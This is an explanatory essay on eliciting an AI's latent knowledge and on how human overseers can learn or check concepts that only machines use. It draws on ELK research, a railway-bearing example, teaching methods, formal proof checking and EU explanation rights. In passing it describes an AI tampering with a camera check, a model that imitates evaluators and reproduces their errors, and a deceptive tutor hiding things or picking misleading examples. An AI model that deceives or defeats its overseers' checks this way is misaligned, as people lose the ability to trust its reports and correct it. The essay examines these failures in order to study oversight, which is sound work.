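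Translation can be easy even when people and machines represent things differently. A person may think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad, while the predictor stores what is at every point in space. The reporter then only has to find the diamond's coordinates and pick the option that covers them.

Training a reporter to reveal what an AI knows is harder when people lack a concept the AI uses. Suppose the AI's plan relies on a fact about transistors, unknown to physicists, that lets it corrupt the camera's memory. People can't put such cases into the training data because they would not recognize them. A reporter that reasons perfectly with everything people know would pass the training and still miss the tampering. AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but Christiano and colleagues point out that training a network that exploits the fact may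 take far less computation than doing the science that explains it.

In the worst case, called ontology mismatch, the model that predicts best has no part that corresponds to a human concept such as "diamond". For example, an AI might forecast society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. Even if people could inspect this model, they would not know how to use it to answer their own questions.

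Christiano and colleagues also tried to favour the direct translator by penalizing complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator has to connect human concepts with the machine's, and it becomes more complicated the more these differ. If they differ enough, the translator may be more complicated than the simulator, and the penalty would then favour the simulator.

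### Results since 2021

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would make significant progress or understand clearly why the problem was hard. In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), proved a theorem that explains part of the difficulty. They define an honest answer as the one the AI itself considers most likely. If Y is the thing in question and P stands for the AI's own probabilities, then

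y is honest if P(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the AI observes) for every other answer y′

Suppose engineers train an AI to judge whether computer code is correct, and every label they give is right. The AI might learn to judge whether the code is correct, or to predict whether an engineer would think so. These differ only for code with flaws too subtle for the engineers to notice, and the training data contains no such code. The theorem shows that if a training method doesn't favor one equally capable AI over another, it may produce the one that imitates the engineers, even though their labels were all right. If the feedback contains errors that the AI can learn to predict, a fully capable AI is certain to reproduce those errors.

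The problem may still have a solution. A method could choose between the two AIs in other ways, such as by examining their activations, as natural language autoencoders try to do. The theorem also assumes that people and the AI have the same variables and the same names for them. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean, without that assumption, for an AI to answer honestly about something that corresponds to nothing in its picture of the world.

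An AI might also be able to answer every question people ask and still have a concept they lack. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear translation between two sets of features:

human features = Ψ(machine features)

where Ψ is a linear function. For example, suppose a pear sorter gives each pear one score for ripeness, which is the average of its softness and its colour, and a machine stores the two separately. A pear with softness 2 and colour 4 gets a ripeness of 3, and so does one with softness 4 and colour 2. The machine can always work out the sorter's score, but the sorter can't tell these two pears apart. If only one of them is going to rot, honest answers about ripeness won't help her find it.

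*Natural Latents* (2025) offers more hope. It gives conditions that guarantee translation between two agents who make the same predictions using different hidden variables. Roughly, the variable must be recoverable from any of several separate parts of the data, and it must account for everything those parts have in common. The temperature of a cold store meets both conditions, because any of several thermometers would reveal it and it explains why their readings rise and fall together. The paper also cites evidence that people and neural networks already share many concepts. But the guarantee doesn't cover a concept that depends on one small detail, such as a mark on a pear's stalk, and people may be most likely to lack concepts of this kind.

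*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality and telling it how good the oversight of each answer is. After training, people would ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator would judge the result. The model would have to extrapolate beyond the evaluators used in training, and an ideal evaluator might accept an answer that real overseers could not understand.

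Researchers can most easily test methods for eliciting a model's hidden knowledge on facts that they already know. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that conceal or misstate some facts, and counts how many of these facts each method brings out. This is a good test of whether a model will disclose facts it has learned, but it can't show how a model should respond when its overseers would not understand the answer.

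### A word that is right nine times in ten

Suppose a railway uses a neural network to listen to its trains' wheel bearings. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The network flags bearings with a property that engineers have no word for. The nearest word is "worn", and in 900 of 1,000 inspections a bearing is either both worn and flagged or neither. Twenty of the bearings will fail before their next inspection:

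| | Worn | Not worn |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60, of which 3 will fail | 40, of which 16 will fail |
| Not flagged | 60, of which none will fail | 840, of which 1 will fail |

Engineers prevent 19 failures if they replace the bearings the network flags, but only 3 if they replace the worn ones. The labels "worn" and "flagged" differ on only 100 of the 1,000 bearings, but those 100 include 16 of the 20 that will fail. Agreement of 90% is also easy to reach, because someone who assumed that the network never flagged anything would be right about 900 bearings too.

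Suppose an overseer asks a language model with access to the network what the network has found, and the model answers "wear". This is not a sound translation by the standard of *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), which requires two symbols to apply to the same things, as "red" and the Latin "rubrum" do. Christiano and colleagues are more permissive. They imagine an AI that knows about viruses and overseers who blame flu on miasma, or bad air. If ten people fall ill after a party, the AI may say that miasma was present, because the overseers' word refers to something real behind such outbreaks, but not if someone poisoned the guests. Likewise, the model could say "wear" for the 60 flagged bearings that are worn, but not for the other 40, where the word is false.

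Using the word more carefully would not solve the problem. If the overseer asks whether one of those 40 bearings is worn, the true answer is "no". That answer is also honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, but it may reassure her about a bearing that is about to fail.

The model could instead list the flagged bearings without describing the concept. This would avoid a false description, and the railway could still replace all 100. But the overseer would have no way to notice if the network started making errors, for instance after a change of lubricant. She would also probably come up with her own description, most likely "worn".

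A better answer is to use the word and say where it fails: "This is similar to wear, but 40 of the 100 flagged bearings are not worn, and in past years most failures came from that group." That one sentence is enough to prevent the most dangerous misunderstanding. To write it, someone has to compare the word with what the network flagged and with records of what failed. The overall error rate is not enough, because "The word is right 90% of the time" is true but omits that the errors include most of the bearings that will fail.

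The railway could also teach the overseer the concept, using recordings of flagged and unflagged bearings and practice with feedback. It would then have to test her on new recordings. By listening for wear, she can score about 90% on a random sample, but only 50% if half the test comes from the 100 bearings where listening for wear gives a different answer from the network's.

If the overseer only has to decide which bearings to replace, the word with its exceptions is probably enough. If she has to catch the network's mistakes, she needs something closer to the concept itself, and a lesson with a demanding test is worth the time. Leaving the concept unexplained is defensible until someone makes the comparison, provided the model reports to her that it has no accurate word for it.

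### True examples that teach a false rule

An overseer who learns from examples depends on whoever chooses them. Suppose the network flags any bearing that clicks or runs hot. A teacher shows the overseer ten flagged bearings that all click and ten unflagged ones that are silent and cool. Every label is correct, but she concludes that the network flags only bearings that click. When it flags a hot, silent one, she will be surprised and may overrule it.

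The learner is misled by her belief about how the teacher chose the examples. Suppose that half of all flagged bearings click, the other half run hot, and none do both. If the teacher had picked ten flagged bearings at random, the chance that all ten would click is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A learner who sees ten clicking bearings, assumes they were chosen at random, and began by thinking the rules "clicks" and "clicks or runs hot" equally likely should now be 99.9% sure of "clicks". If she knew that the teacher always shows clicking bearings, she should still think the two rules equally likely, because the examples would be no evidence about hot bearings. In Bayesian teaching, where a learner assumes that the teacher is trying to help, a one-sided selection can mislead her even more.

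Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty doesn't cover misleading choices of examples, because it applies to one answer at a time and each label is an honest answer. A teacher can also mislead this way without intending to. Examples are often chosen by taking the cases that activate a feature most strongly. If clicking bearings activate it slightly more than hot ones do, the learner will see only clicking bearings. A model rewarded when overseers say they have understood could also learn to choose examples that fit a word they already have, which would be the teaching equivalent of the human simulator.

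Random samples are the simplest protection, if someone other than the teacher draws them from the network's actual verdicts. But they can miss rare cases. If hot bearings make up a share p of the flagged ones, the chance that n random flagged bearings include none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 5%, a set of ten examples contains no hot bearings about 60% of the time, and 59 examples are needed for a 95% chance of including at least one. In the earlier case, flagged bearings that are not worn make up 4% of the total, so a random sample of 50 bearings would contain about two of them.

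A teacher can compensate by looking for counterexamples, cases where the learner's current rule gives the wrong answer. One flagged bearing that is hot but silent is enough to refute the rule "clicks". The teacher has to know the learner's rule to find such a case, so the learner should state it before she sees more examples. A second model could also search for counterexamples and earn a reward for each one it finds. This would make her less likely to keep a false rule because it suits the teacher.

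Learners should also be able to choose cases themselves. An engineer who wonders whether temperature matters can check how the network classifies a hot, silent bearing, even if the teacher would have left that case out. She should get the classification directly from the network, since a teacher trying to mislead her could misreport it. But she can only test properties she thinks of, and she may not think of the one that matters for a concept only machines have. She therefore also needs random samples and counterexamples, and an honest teacher would tell her how it chose each set.

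### A model as a tutor

Interactive teaching makes it easier for learners to ask about their own cases. Kim and colleagues imagine a language model that plays chess as well as AlphaZero and teaches a grandmaster one of its concepts. It identifies that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower manoeuvres, introduces a new word for the concept, and designs puzzles around that difficulty. The player can interrupt with questions. In the actual grandmaster experiment, the players received a fixed set of puzzles and could not ask AlphaZero anything.

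Kim and colleagues say their proposal depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could steer the conversation away from anything it was hiding, and even a cooperative conversation may leave out important behaviour. For high-stakes safety work, such as checking a model for hidden goals, they think methods that inspect its internals directly may be a better fit. They wrote in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted people to use that time to catch up.

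A model may also be willing to explain itself but unable to. Kim and colleagues note that models have little understanding of why they do some things well and others badly. For instance, a model may handle very long texts poorly without knowing it. They suggest a person could help the model discover this by proposing hypothetical cases and comparing its answers.

Kim and colleagues also expect this conversational method to be hard to evaluate. The learner's replies shape the lesson, so no two people receive the same one, and experimenters can't easily repeat a conversation or isolate what made it work. Language models could play the learner in early tests, but Kim and colleagues want human learners in the final ones. A conversation also leaves no explanation that others can inspect, so they suggest that the model write a report at the end for people to check.

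One proposal for models that might be deceptive is open-model surgery. Researchers would change part of the model's internal calculation while it explained what that part did, much as surgeons talk to a patient who is awake during a brain operation. If the model said that a feature detected hot bearings, researchers could test that explanation by suppressing the feature and checking whether the model stopped flagging hot bearings.

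Under the proposal, the tutor selects the words, the examples and the quizzes, so an overseer who passes every quiz may have learned only what the tutor chose to teach her. Someone else should therefore draw the final test from the model's recorded verdicts.

### Checking the result instead

An overseer may not need a machine's concept if she can check what the machine produces. Mathematics provides the best examples. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that on 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The result implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is computationally hard. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for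 years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes a second proof, this one of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version existed the next day.

Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, even if no mathematician has had the idea behind the steps before. People only have to trust the small program that does the checking and make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. For that, they need only the concepts in the statement of the theorem, which they already had. Mathematicians can rely on the theorem before they learn the new construction, though they still have to learn it to use it elsewhere.

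Most decisions can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. The railway could find out whether a flagged bearing was about to fail by leaving it on the train, but it would not want to do that. Testing the bearings on a rig takes time and covers only the conditions the rig can reproduce. Some goals, such as a fair criminal sentence or a good education, have no formal statement for a computer to check. In the vault example, the camera was supposed to be the check, but the AI's plan defeated it.

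Statistics can partly replace proof when a decision is common and its result soon becomes clear. If a system handles n randomly chosen cases without a failure, its failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

3/n

A run of 300 successes with no failures shows that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million successes, and even those would provide little evidence about conditions the test didn't include. An overseer who understood the concept might be able to predict what would happen in new conditions.

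Where no outside check exists, Christiano and colleagues would rely on the AI's honest answers about results, an approach they call narrow elicitation. The AI has to answer unambiguous questions in terms people already understand, such as whether anyone has been hurt, but it doesn't have to explain new concepts. They think there is a good chance this would be enough to use powerful AI safely. If AI keeps people safe and gives them time to grow wiser, people can leave the harder questions to their future selves.

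Narrow elicitation requires much less of an AI than teaching people everything it knows, but it leaves some disturbing things unreported. Christiano and colleagues imagine a man called Bob, who has tiny machines in his brain that people don't understand. In their view, if the machines make Bob say "7" when someone asks for a random number, the AI can explain his answer as "chance". But if the machines supply his answer when someone asks for the capital of France, the AI should not say that he learned it at school, because people have a definite idea of how he normally remembers such things. Many overseers would want to hear about the machines in both cases. Narrow elicitation also requires an AI that translates honestly. The vault illustrates this problem, which nobody has yet solved.

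### The right to an explanation in European law

The EU's AI Act already gives some people a right to an explanation. Under the current text of *Article 86*, published by the AI Act Service Desk on a European Commission website, a person can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the organisation used a high-risk AI system to help make the decision, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

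High-risk uses include recruitment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement and migration. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

The article doesn't require anyone to explain the machine's concepts. Suppose a bank turns down a loan because a network found a pattern in the applicant's spending that nobody can name. The bank could explain that the network's score was decisive and that spending affected the score more than income did. It is unclear whether that would cover "the main elements of the decision", since courts have not yet applied the article to such a case.

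The right has little practical effect for now. The Act's general application starts in August 2026, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that determine which of these systems count as high-risk. The delay does not formally apply to Article 86 because it is limited to another chapter of the Act, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

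The Commission had told member states, in a presentation included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The right may therefore already be in force, but nobody has to comply with it yet. Even after December 2027, the Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

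People affected by fully automated decisions can also use the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. AlgoSoc describes an opinion by Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's top court, that the GDPR gives people a right to learn both the method of calculation and the reasons for a particular result. In February 2025 the court ruled, in a case about an automated credit check, that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. By that standard, a network's weights would not count as an explanation, even though they describe its concepts completely.

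*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues that people must always be able to get a meaningful explanation of AI decisions that affect them, one good enough to let them challenge the decision. Under a strict version of this demand, organisations could not use a system for such decisions if it relied on a concept that nobody can explain.

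### Whether to use what nobody can explain

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that explanations added to an opaque model afterwards are often wrong about how it works, and that a model people can understand is often just as accurate. For example, a few short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system that American courts used. She suggested that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if an understandable one performs equally well.

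This proposal has little downside when the opaque model has no useful knowledge of its own. If the model does have such knowledge, a stricter ban could do a lot of harm. For example, if the railway could act only on properties that its engineers understood, it would replace worn bearings and prevent 3 failures instead of 19.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) defended the use of medical AI whose workings people don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without fully understanding why it helps, relying instead on trials. London argued that medical AI should likewise be proven accurate and reliable for a specific use, and that requiring explanations could deprive patients of better diagnoses.

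The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug stays the same after its trial, but a company can retrain a network, and a hospital can buy a new scanner that changes the images the network receives. Doctors also know enough physiology to suspect which patients might react badly to a drug, but they may have no idea in which cases a machine-only concept might fail. A reasonable condition for using an unexplained system is therefore that someone keeps testing it on new cases and can stop using it.

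The railway could meet that condition, but a court that used an unexplained score to decide how long to imprison someone would find it much harder. The court never learns what the prisoner would have done if released earlier, and good results across thousands of other cases would not show the prisoner whether the score was wrong in this one. To challenge the score, the prisoner needs to know the reasons behind it, which might include an old conviction that belonged to someone else. In a case like this, a decision that the court can explain is probably worth some loss of accuracy.
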